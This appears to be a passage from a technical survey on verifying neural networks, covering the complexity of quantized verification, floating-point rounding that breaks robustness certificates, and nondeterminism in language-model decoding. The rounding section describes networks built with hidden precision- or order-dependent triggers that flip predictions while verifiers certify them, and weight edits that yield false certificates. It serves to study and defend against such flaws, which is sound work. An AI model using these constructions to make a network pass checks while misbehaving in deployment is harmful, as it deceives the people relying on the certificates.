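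Even QVIP solves few cases when the radius is close to the true distance to an attack. For the network with two hidden layers, it solved only 4% of the cases at a radius of 6 with 28 threads, but 74.5% at a radius of 30, where attacks are easy to find. More bits had made the problem harder for bit vectors, but they generally did not for QVIP. With eight bits, QVIP solved every case at a radius of 6 in half a second on average, probably because the eight-bit network was more robust and this radius was no longer close to the distance to an attack.

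### Is the quantized problem harder?

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the length of their description. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. In verification, the answer is "yes" when a counterexample exists.

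For a real-valued ReLU network whose specification consists of linear inequalities, the proof that a counterexample exists can be a list of which neurons are active, because linear programming can then find the counterexample. For a quantized network, the proof is simpler because it can be the counterexample itself, a short list of integers, and the checker only has to run the network on it. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that verification is NP-complete in both cases.

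This seems to contradict a theorem by Henzinger and colleagues, who proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes NP, and most researchers believe that it is larger. But the theorem assumes that the specification can apply logical operations to all the bits of a number at once, and that the problem states the width of the numbers in binary. A width of 1,048,576 bits then takes only 21 digits to write down, so a short problem description can involve very wide numbers.

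The proof uses such numbers to store truth tables. One example is the statement "for every x there is a y that differs from x", where x and y are 0 or 1. A two-bit number represents each variable, with one bit for each value of x. The network outputs the constant 01 for x and, for y, accepts any two-bit input and outputs it unchanged. The specification requires the two outputs to differ in both bits. The input 10 satisfies it, so the statement is true. A statement with k "for every" variables needs numbers with 2ᵏ bits. Deciding whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

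Alsmann and colleagues write that there is "widespread misunderstanding" about this theorem. It gives only a lower bound, and they attribute the increase from NP to PSPACE to the richer specifications instead of to quantization. Henzinger and colleagues had themselves noted that their specifications can express more than most applications need. The 2026 paper separates the cases:

| What the problem states | Linear specifications | Bit-vector specifications |
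|---|---|---|
| A network that is already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights and a fixed-point format, width in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights and a floating-point format, width in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard; PSPACE-complete if the exponent has a fixed width |

The complexity therefore increases only when bit-vector specifications are combined with a bit width that the problem gives just as a number. For an already quantized network, the problem stays in NP even with bit-vector specifications, because the weights are written out in full and the description is at least as long as the numbers are wide. The entries for linear specifications with a separate format are the least certain, because their proof relies on exact linear programs having short solutions and doesn't work out how rounding affects this.

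Henzinger and colleagues gave their theorem as part of the reason tools for quantized networks lagged behind those for real-valued ones. But their own six-bit digit classifiers belong in the first row of the table, where the problem is NP-complete. QVIP's speed-up on the same networks also suggests that much of the gap came from the choice of solver. Still, NP-completeness doesn't guarantee fast verification, since problems in the same class can need very different amounts of work.

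### The distance to language models

The largest network in these experiments has 2,238 neurons. OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model from the routing experiments, represents each token as a vector of 2,048 numbers at every layer. Attention also multiplies values that both depend on the input, while QVIP's linear constraints allow only multiplication by fixed weights.

Error bounds need far less computation, but they grow too quickly with depth. If each of 32 layers can double the error it receives and add up to 0.01 of its own, the accumulated bound is about 43 million.

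If only a language model's weights are rounded to four bits, the result is a new network with no additional jumps, and a verifier can treat it like any other, apart from the rounding in its floating-point arithmetic. If the intermediate results are also low-bit integers, every layer adds its own jumps and the allowance 2E applies. E is then most likely to be small in models whose layers have constants close to 1.

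## Floating-point rounding and certificates for deployed networks

Floating-point arithmetic rounds the results of most additions and multiplications, so even an unquantized network rounds its numbers. The program that runs therefore computes a step function with very small steps, while most verifiers prove statements about the continuous function it approximates.

### A grid whose spacing grows

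A floating-point number is an integer with a limited number of binary digits, multiplied by a power of two. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. Between 1 and 2, its numbers are about 0.00000012 apart, and the spacing doubles at every power of two, reaching 1/16 around one million and 2 at 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. A quantized network has the same step everywhere, whereas floating-point rounding changes a result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴ of its size, except for extremely small numbers. Large intermediate values can therefore cause large errors even if they cancel later.

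For the same reason, the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a program might add A, 1 and −A in 32-bit arithmetic, where A is 16,777,216. If it adds from left to right, A + 1 falls halfway between two grid points and rounds back to A, so the total is 0. If it adds A and −A first, the total is 1. In the 64-bit format, which keeps 53 binary digits, both orders give 1.

A neuron with 512 inputs adds 512 products in an order that is hard to predict. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) give several reasons in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*: processors split sums among parallel units, libraries choose between algorithms for the same operation, and some libraries merge neighbouring layers to save time.

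The resulting errors are usually tiny but irregular. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed one pixel by up to a millionth and saw the logits fluctuate erratically, although no ReLU switched between its two pieces. Such errors can occur even in a single function, such as x/(1 + |x|), an example Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. In exact arithmetic this function always rises with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 when x increases from 15 to about 15.000003.

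### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact, real-valued output. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce on its hardware.

Careful verifiers use interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This makes them theoretically sound, but they may not be practically sound. For example, if A is 16,777,216 and such a verifier computes 1 + 1 + A from left to right in single precision, no step needs rounding and both bounds equal the exact answer, 16,777,218. A program that instead adds the 1s to A one at a time returns 16,777,216, which is outside the bounds, because each sum rounds back to A. Running the verifier in exact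 arithmetic would not help, because its answer is already exact.

Interval arithmetic covers the program's result if it uses the same precision and adds in the same order, which requires the program's order to be fixed and known. If the order varies between runs, the verifier has to cover every order that can occur.

### Networks that respond to their environment

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently in different environments. They added neurons to an MNIST digit classifier. Some of these neurons compute sums like the ones above, which have one value in some environments and another value in others, and the rest use the difference to change the predicted label. This trigger doesn't depend on the image. The network classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly when the trigger is off and 0.11% when it is on.

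Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They ran β-CROWN in three configurations, making ten configurations in total. A configuration passed if it certified none of the first 100 test images. To see which triggers work in practice, they also ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images.

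| What the network responds to | Environments where the trigger was on | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Whichever precision it targeted | 0 of 10 |
| Order, easy for verifiers | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The precision result is the clearest. Each verifier worked in one precision and missed a trigger that was on only in the other. The addition-order results are weaker evidence of a practical threat, because the trigger that no verifier detected was never on in the tests, but they do show that the verifiers don't cover every possible order. Szász and colleagues consider the four passes on the harder network lucky, since wider bounds or a different order of additions could have included the right value by accident.

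Batch size alone can determine whether a trigger is on. With the PyTorch library on a GPU, and with the same weights, images and machine, the easy trigger was on when the network processed one image at a time and off when it processed ten.

### Is practical soundness harder to compute?

To find the exact range of possible results, a verifier would need the orders that give the smallest and largest sums. Ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways, counting every grouping but treating x + y and y + x as the same. Sorting the numbers doesn't reliably find the two orders. For A and three copies of 1.25, adding from largest to smallest gives A + 6, while adding from smallest to largest gives only A + 4, but for 1, 1 and A, adding from largest to smallest gives the smallest sum.

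Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard. They have no proof, but they note that a similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error, is known to be NP-hard when the numbers have mixed signs.

However, a sound verifier doesn't need the exact range. A standard result says that the sum of n numbers is off by at most about

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

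whatever the order. For 1, 1 and A, this is about 2, so the result must lie between about A and A + 4. This interval contains the result of every order, and computing it takes one pass over the numbers. The conjecture therefore concerns exact ranges. A looser bound is easy to compute, but it may be too loose to certify anything.

### How a Lipschitz certificate fails

Most Lipschitz certificates underestimate the distance to the decision boundary, and this slack might absorb the rounding error. Murray (2026) tests this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* by attacking a certifier that compares the margin over each rival class with a pairwise Lipschitz constant. The certifier computes with exact fractions, and its developers have formally proved it correct for networks that run in real arithmetic.

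Murray found 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers. In each case, the running program classified a certified input differently from another input within the certified radius. The radii were only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 with 32-bit arithmetic, and about 0.0004 to 0.009 with FP16, which keeps 11 significant binary digits. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around every certified test image found no counterexample for the 32-bit models.

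Murray then changed the models' weights so that the networks add a constant of one to four million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect from the logits. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large values cause large rounding errors, which remain after the subtraction. For MNIST, the difference between exact and computed logits grew about a millionfold, yet accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%.

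The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3, and the search refuted 24 of these certificates. It refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 (7.9%) for CIFAR-10. These counts are minimums, because the search can miss counterexamples.

### The error that the margin must absorb

As with quantized networks, the solution is to keep the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bound the rounding error separately. Let D_i be the largest possible distance between the exact and computed outputs of layer i. Ignoring biases and very small terms,

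D_i ≤ ‖W‖ · D_{i−1} + (n + 1) · u · ‖ |W| ‖ · r,

where W is the layer's weight matrix, n is its number of inputs, and r is the largest possible length of its input vector. The matrix |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, because rounding errors don't necessarily cancel when the products do. The bound holds for any order of additions.

Both r and D_i must cover every input in the region, since the program rounds at each of them. The class is certain to stay the same if its computed margin m over each rival satisfies

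m > L · ε + E_x + E_ε,

where L is the pairwise Lipschitz constant, E_x bounds the error in the margin at x, and E_ε bounds it at any input within ε. In the earlier example with a margin of 1.4 and a constant of 1.75, a radius of 0.5 uses up 0.875. The certificate survives if the two error bounds add up to less than 0.525. The certifier also has to prove that no intermediate value exceeds the largest number in the format.

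The Lipschitz constants must also be rounded safely. Murray replaces the power method with Gram iteration, which approaches a matrix's largest singular value from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix M by MᵀM, which squares the largest singular value each time. The square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries is an upper bound on its largest singular value. Taking roots to undo the squarings turns this into a bound for M and shrinks the overestimate. For a matrix with 512 rows, the initial bound can be more than 22 times the true value, but after 12 rounds it is less than 0.1% too high, apart from a small allowance for rounding. The computation took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 model, compared with tens of hours in exact fractions.

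### How many certificates survive

Murray tested ReLU networks without convolutions on six tasks. HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics, and the two EMNIST tasks contain handwritten characters. The table gives the share of test inputs certified for 32-bit execution, whether or not the predicted label is correct.

| Model | Radius | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case error bound | Bound tightened by measurement |
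|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |
| HIGGS, 1,024 neurons per layer | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.2% | 85.0% | 85.7% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.8% | 74.1% | 76.2% |

For the last column, the certifier also runs the network at x in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment, to measure how far the 32-bit values are from nearly exact ones and how large the values in each layer are. The certifier then adds an allowance for the other inputs in the region, so the certificate remains sound.

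On CIFAR-10, only 41% of the certificates survive the worst-case bound, and 71% survive with measurements. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the term L·ε grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 images have long vectors and a small radius, so the error bounds average 1.09 times L·ε, compared with 0.08 times for the EMNIST model with 62 classes. That model has the same hidden layers and loses little, so network size doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 losses. Many of the lost CIFAR-10 certificates may still be true, since the search found no counterexamples at this radius.

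The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and certified nothing at the usual radii for the modified networks. Rounding eliminated no certificates in 64-bit arithmetic, but it eliminated all of them for every model in FP16. For a sum of 512 products, the relative error bound is about 0.003% in 32-bit arithmetic but 28% in FP16. Many accelerators multiply in 16 bits and add in 32, which causes smaller errors, but the theory doesn't yet model this.

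Other methods can lose many more verified images when they account soundly for rounding. In its 32-bit setting, GPUPoly, a graphics-card version of DeepPoly, verified 90.5% of the test images on the MNIST model but at most 0.02% on each of the other four image models. With a more lenient treatment of rounding, it kept 99.6% of its exact-arithmetic results on MNIST and between 1.3% and 70% on the others.

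### How much this matters in practice

A certificate computed in exact arithmetic offers no protection against someone who controls the weights, as the modified networks show. This is a realistic concern for a company that accepts an outside model because a verifier certified it. For an ordinary 32-bit network with wide margins, Murray's search suggests that rounding rarely matters at useful radii.

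An attacker who controls only the input has less scope to exploit rounding errors. Jia and Rinard found false certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier, by darkening images until it could only just certify them. Reducing the brightness factor by another ten-millionth or less would have made certification fail. The false certificates are real errors, but certifying a slightly smaller radius would probably have avoided them.

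Lower precision changes this assessment. In FP16, Murray's false certificates have radii thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic, and no sound method in the comparison could certify anything.

### What a certificate has to state

A certificate for a deployed network has to describe the arithmetic that it covers:

- The number format of the weights, the intermediate results and the running sums, and the treatment of extremely small numbers. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces these with zero in 32-bit arithmetic, which requires slightly larger error terms.
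- The kernels, which are the routines that carry out each operation. The error bound above covers ordinary sums of products in any order. It doesn't cover Winograd convolution, a faster algorithm that computes different intermediate values, or functions such as sigmoid that the mathematical library itself rounds.
- The order of additions, unless the error bound covers every order. Fixing the order usually means fixing the hardware, the software versions and the batch size as well.

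If a bound holds for every order of operations, the batch size doesn't matter unless changing it makes the library switch to another kernel or format. ONNX, the file format that most verifiers read, doesn't record the order of operations. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, PyTorch and Keras let users fix the choice of algorithm, but the ONNX runtime doesn't.

Verifying the program code instead would account for these details, but current tools are not ready for it. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 examples of neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% and a wrong one for 3%, and left the rest undecided. Integer networks avoid the problem of summation order, because integer sums are the same in any order as long as they don't overflow.

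A deployment can also check its results while it runs. *TAO* (2025) describes a protocol that accepts each operation's output if it lies within a tolerance, so different machines don't have to agree bit for bit. Some of these tolerances come from measured errors instead of proven bounds, so passing the check doesn't by itself establish the error bound that a certificate needs.

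## Greedy decoding: one argmax per token

In greedy decoding, a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and argmax picks the token with the highest logit. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 argmax operations, and each one affects the input to the next, as in the ACAS Xu control loop.

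None of these steps involves a random draw. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that greedy decoding is deterministic as long as the weights, prompt, decoding settings and numerical environment stay the same. On a busy server, the numerical environment often differs between two requests, and differences in rounding can then change which of two tokens with nearly equal logits is chosen.

### The gap must be wide enough at every step

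Suppose that two runs have the same text so far but round differently, and that no logit differs by more than δ between them. By the gap rule for top-k selection, here with k = 1, both runs pick the same token if the gap g between the two best tokens satisfies

g > 2δ.

A smaller gap can also be safe. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) states that the argmax flips exactly when errors raise some other token's logit, relative to the winner's, by more than the original gap between them. Errors that raise both logits equally leave that gap unchanged.

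If the condition holds at every step, both runs generate the same text. They start from the same prompt, so a wide enough gap at the first step gives the same first token. The input to the second step is then also the same, and the argument repeats. A verifier therefore only has to check the gaps along one text, not along the enormous number of texts that other tokens could lead to.

After a flip, the argument no longer applies. The bound δ compares two runs on the same text, but the runs now read texts that differ by a whole token. In the following invented example, a model answers a question about the capital of Australia, and rounding can change each logit by up to 0.03:

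| Step | Best token | Runner-up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | Canberra | 2.10 |
| 2 | capital | answer | 1.35 |
| 3 | is | of | 0.04 |
| 4 | Canberra | the | 7.80 |
| 5 | full stop | comma | 0.90 |

The gap must exceed 0.06 at each step, and only step 3 fails. If "of" is chosen there, the answer may become "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The wide gap at step 4 doesn't rule this out, because it was computed for the text "The capital is". The whole answer is certain only if δ is below 0.02, half of the narrowest gap. Without step 3, any δ below 0.45 would be small enough.

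*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the same rule to attackers who tamper with training data. It certifies each token against a certain number of changes to the data, and uses the smallest number among the first L tokens to certify them together.

### How often the same prompt gives a different text

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 1,000 runs of Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", with 1,000 tokens generated per run. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and different token choices later on split the larger group further.

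The main cause was the server's load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which its kernels add numbers. Repeating the same matrix multiplication at the same batch size gave identical bits every time. But a user can't control the other requests in the batch, so the result looks random to them.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on test scores. They ran four models in BF16, FP16 and the 32-bit format FP32, testing each format under all twelve combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the results for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first three columns of figures show the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, and the last two show the standard deviation of answer length, in tokens, averaged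 over the problems.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

With 30 problems, each answer is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 points corresponds to fewer than three answers. That is still enough to change which of two similar models appears better. The first two models write long chains of reasoning, with a limit of 32,768 tokens compared with 2,048 for the others. Longer answers contain more token choices that can flip, and the higher limit explains part of the difference in how much answer length varies.

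FP32 did not remove every difference. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the first model's texts diverged on 2.2% of problems in FP32 and on over 90% in BF16.

In one flip that Yuan and colleagues show, the words "know" and "have" had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, a logit gap of about 0.125. In another run the probabilities were practically equal, and greedy decoding chose "have". Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so for logits in that range, moving one logit to the next BF16 number would close the gap.

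The risk per token is small. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, compared batched runs of five models with a deterministic reference and found that 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens flipped, counting only steps at which the texts had not yet diverged. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, the rate was 0.48%. If that rate held at every step, half the texts would have diverged after about 144 tokens, and fewer than 1% would still match the reference after 1,000.

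### Narrow gaps matter more than accumulated error

Yuan and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate during generation until the texts diverge. Chu and colleagues found no such build-up. They tracked the intermediate results that a model stores for each token and reuses to generate later ones. The difference from the reference stayed flat until the first flip, when it jumped to between 12 and 82 times its previous level.

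Du and colleagues looked for error accumulating through the layers. They ran the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and FP16, and 49% to 100% of the prompts gave different texts, depending on the model and the task. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, gave different texts for 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. The accumulated error at the last of its 22 layers was slightly smaller where the texts diverged (1.02) than where they agreed (1.14). But the gap between the logits of the two best tokens was about 0.04 where the texts diverged and 5.7 where they agreed, and in 30 of the 59 cases the two logits were exactly equal in BF16.

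The gaps are small partly by definition, since a flip can only happen when the gap changes by more than its own size. The more informative result is that the size of the accumulated error didn't distinguish the two groups, though without any error there would be no flips.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) sorted 32,640 decisions of a small Qwen model by gap. Changing the batch size from 1 to 32 in FP16 flipped 62 of them, all with gaps below 0.05. Only 4.3% of the decisions had gaps that narrow, and fewer than one in twenty of those flipped.

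In another comparison on one GPU, there were 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. In both 16-bit formats, 99.9% of the changes in the gap were no larger than six grid steps, which is 0.375 in BF16 and 0.047 in FP16. In BF16, changing the batch size altered more than half of the gaps at 256 tokens but none at 512. Someone who tested only the longer texts could wrongly conclude that the system is deterministic.

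*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) reports similar variation in token probabilities across four models and several types of GPU. The variation was largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and very small near 0 and 1. Softmax accounts for much of this pattern. With two candidate tokens, a small change d in the gap between their logits changes a probability p by about p·(1 − p)·d, which is 0.25d at p = 0.5 but only 0.01d at p = 0.99. If the noise is similar across models, they differ in reproducibility mainly because some write longer answers or have narrow gaps more often.

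Outputs that differ in text can still give the same result. Du and colleagues found that only 26.2% of the programs Qwen2.5-3B wrote were identical in BF16 and FP16, but 97.6% gave the same test outcome. On 19 out of 100 mathematics problems, however, the same model was right in one format and wrong in the other, even though its overall accuracy was almost the same in both (27% and 28%).

### What the remedies cost

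The condition g > 2δ suggests three kinds of remedy: reducing δ, handling narrow gaps separately, or widening the gaps.

Higher precision reduces δ. LayerCast, a method by Yuan and colleagues, does all arithmetic in FP32 but stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory. Fixed-order kernels add numbers in the same order for every batch size, so batch size no longer affects the logits. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving language models, adopted such kernels.

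Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, keep the ordinary kernels but check the tokens by recomputing them deterministically, and replace any that differ. MarginGate, by Chu and colleagues, runs such a check only when the gap falls below a threshold. Du and colleagues also recompute only when the gap is narrow, but they limit this to the last layer, which turns the model's internal vector into logits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead train the model to have wider gaps.

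| Remedy | Effect on the texts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 throughout (Yuan and colleagues) | Divergence on MATH500 falls from over 90% to 2.2% | About twice the time and memory |
| LayerCast (Yuan and colleagues) | Divergence on MATH500 falls to below 3.4% | 133–374% more time, as measured by Chu and colleagues |
| Fixed-order kernels (Thinking Machines Lab) | 1 text instead of 80 in 1,000 runs | 62% more time |
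| Checking every token (Gond and colleagues) | Restores determinism | 48–72% more time, as measured by Chu and colleagues |
| Checking narrow gaps (Chu and colleagues) | All calibration texts match the reference | 9–85% more time |
| Last layer in FP32 at narrow gaps (Du and colleagues) | Divergence between BF16 and FP16 falls from 59% to 37% | Less than 4% more time |
| Margin training (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty) | Divergence between batch sizes falls from 53.8% to 38.1% | 2.9 points of accuracy |

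The rows come from different models and tests, so they are only roughly comparable. The slowdown also depends on the software. Chu and colleagues found that fixed-order kernels more than doubled the running time on their GPU, a much larger slowdown than Thinking Machines Lab's.

The remedies also protect against different changes. Fixed-order kernels remove the effect of batch size, however narrow the gaps are, but two servers that use different number formats can still produce different texts. FP32 arithmetic can't fully remove the differences between formats either if the stored weights have already been rounded differently. When Du and colleagues tried FP32 arithmetic on such weights with TinyLlama, 12% of the texts for the mathematics problems still differed.

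### Recomputing only at narrow gaps

MarginGate saves the most time when narrow gaps are rare. For Llama-3.1-8B, it checked 18.6% of steps and took 29% longer than ordinary BF16 decoding, compared with 65% longer when checking every token. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it checked almost half the steps and took 85% longer, more than the 72% for checking every token. The prototype restarts generation when it corrects a token, so a better implementation could be faster.

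Chu and colleagues set their threshold from tests, so it is not a proven bound. In calibration runs with Llama-3.1-8B, no measured logit changed by more than 0.91, so a threshold of about 1.8 should have been enough. With a threshold of 2, 1.7% of the texts still differed. A flip at a gap of 2 or more means that some logit changed by at least 1, so the calibration had missed the largest changes. They raised the threshold to 4, which caught every flip in their tests, but a rarer and larger change could still cause a flip that the threshold misses.

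Du and colleagues recompute the last layer in FP32 when the gap is below 0.001, which happens at about 1% of steps. This gives both runs identical logits if they pass the same vector to the layer, but it can't correct errors already in that vector. For TinyLlama, the method recomputed a step with a gap below the threshold in 30 of the 59 diverging texts and repaired 22 of them. In the other 29, the gap was above the threshold at the step where the texts diverged.

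The improvement disappears at batch sizes of 8 or more, where differences from earlier layers dominate. The improvement is only one percentage point when all the model's matrix multiplications use an 8-bit format. The method therefore suits a single user or a small audit better than a busy server.

More precision in part of the network doesn't always help. Recomputing the last layer in FP32 at every step took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary decoding, and the texts agreed for 60% of the mathematics problems, compared with 63% when the layer was recomputed only at narrow gaps. The three-point difference is weak evidence, but extending FP32 to the normalization step before the last layer lowered agreement to 44%. According to Du and colleagues, changing the arithmetic at steps that were already safe can create new flips.

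### Training for wider gaps

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty add a penalty to the training objective whenever the gap between the logits of the model's top two tokens is below a target m. They set m = 2Q, where 99.9% of the measured changes in the gap are no larger than Q. They justify the factor of two by arguing that both logits can move. But Q is computed from changes in the gap itself, so a gap above Q would be enough for 99.9% of those changes. Still, 2Q gave the best trade-off among the tested targets for four of six models.

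In a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics problems, the penalty reduced the number of flips by 35%, from 197 with ordinary fine-tuning to 128. It also reduced accuracy from 35.9% to 33.1%. Smaller targets reduced accuracy less but prevented fewer flips.

The penalty makes narrow gaps rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The widest gap at which a token flipped was 0.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.625 with the penalty. A method like MarginGate would therefore need about the same threshold to catch every flip, though it would run somewhat fewer checks. The benefit didn't carry over to programming tasks, where slightly more texts diverged than before. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty only trained models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters, so the effect on larger models is unknown.

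### Reproducible answers can still be fragile

These remedies concern repeated runs of the same prompt. A system that returns the same text every time for one prompt can still give a different answer when a user adds a comma.

In the example about Australia, fixed-order kernels would make the answer reproducible across batch sizes despite the gap of 0.04. But if replacing one word in the question can change each logit by up to 0.5, the gap must exceed 1 to guarantee the same token, so both step 3 and step 5 are uncertain. Robustness to changed prompts requires a bound δ that covers every permitted prompt, which is usually much larger than the bound for rounding alone.

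Tests of this kind of robustness can also be misleading. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-4o-mini under greedy decoding on five altered versions of each prompt. It measures robustness as the share of alterations that leave the whole output unchanged, so a prompt scores 80% even when one of the five alterations changes its output.

The experiment ran on a provider's servers, where the load can also change an output. Such a change would be mistaken for sensitivity to the prompt. Sending the original prompt several times would show how often the output changes even when the prompt stays the same. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty include a similar control by running every text twice on its own before putting it in a batch.

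## Random token sampling: continuous distributions and output trees

One common way to sample a token is to lay the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, pick a random number u in that interval, and return the token whose segment contains u. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and u = 0.4999, this gives the first token. If the first probability falls to 0.4998 and the second rises to 0.3002, the same u gives the second token, even though no token's probability has changed by more than 0.0002. A verifier can therefore bound the probability of each token even when it can't determine which one will be sampled.

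### How far the distribution can move

Before applying softmax, the program divides each logit z_i by the temperature τ. A low temperature favours the most probable tokens, and a high one makes the probabilities more equal. Suppose that no logit moves by more than η, and let A be any set of tokens, such as all the names of months. The odds of drawing a token from A are

Σ exp(z_i/τ) over the tokens in A, divided by Σ exp(z_i/τ) over all other tokens.

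Each term changes by a factor of at most exp(η/τ), and so do both sums. In the worst case one sum grows while the other shrinks, so the logarithm of the odds moves by at most 2η/τ. The probability of A is the sigmoid function of this logarithm, which is steepest at zero. The largest possible change therefore takes the logarithm from −η/τ to η/τ, and the probability rises by

1/(1 + exp(−η/τ)) − 1/(1 + exp(η/τ)) = tanh(η/2τ).

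This holds for every set A, so it bounds the total variation distance D between the two distributions:

D ≤ tanh(η/2τ) ≤ η/2τ.

With η = 0.02 and τ = 1, D is at most 0.01. Two tokens are enough to reach the first bound exactly, if one starts η below the other and ends η above it.

The factor of 1/2 is the Lipschitz constant of softmax at temperature 1. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that this constant holds in every p-norm, provided the logits and probabilities are measured in the same norm, and that no smaller constant works. At temperature τ the constant is 1/(2τ), so if no logit changes by more than η, no token's probability changes by more than η/(2τ).

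Total variation distance also covers sets of tokens, whose small changes can add up. Nair's bound, which uses the sum of all the logit changes, doesn't help much because it grows with the number of logits that move. If 150,000 logits each move by 0.02, it only limits D to 750, although D can never exceed 1. The argument from the odds avoids this by treating the set A as a single token. The set's combined logit, τ · ln Σ exp(z_i/τ), also moves by at most η, so the same limit applies to a large set as to one token.

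The bound is loose when one token has most of the probability. If one token has a probability of 0.99, every set of tokens has a probability of at least 0.99 or at most 0.01, and the sigmoid is nearly flat in those ranges. With η = 0.02 and τ = 1, D is then at most 0.0004 instead of 0.01.

### Low temperatures

Suppose that one of two tokens trails the other by 0.01 and then leads by 0.01, so that η = 0.01. The total variation distance is 0.005 at τ = 1, 0.05 at τ = 0.1, 0.46 at τ = 0.01 and 0.9999 at τ = 0.001. The distribution is continuous at every positive temperature, but its Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to 1/τ. When τ is below η/2, the bound η/(2τ) exceeds 1 and is uninformative. In the limit as τ approaches zero, sampling becomes argmax and the distribution is discontinuous at ties.

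### Making two draws agree

Two draws can differ even when their distributions are close. For example, two runs that independently choose between the same two equally likely tokens disagree half the time, although their distributions are identical. A coupling avoids this by letting the draws share randomness while each still follows its own distribution.

The best coupling makes the draws agree with probability 1 − D. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2025) describes the standard procedure. The first run draws a token a from its distribution p and passes both a and p to the second run. The second run, with distribution q, keeps a with probability min(1, q_a/p_a). If it rejects a, it draws from the tokens that are more probable under q than under p, in proportion to the excess.

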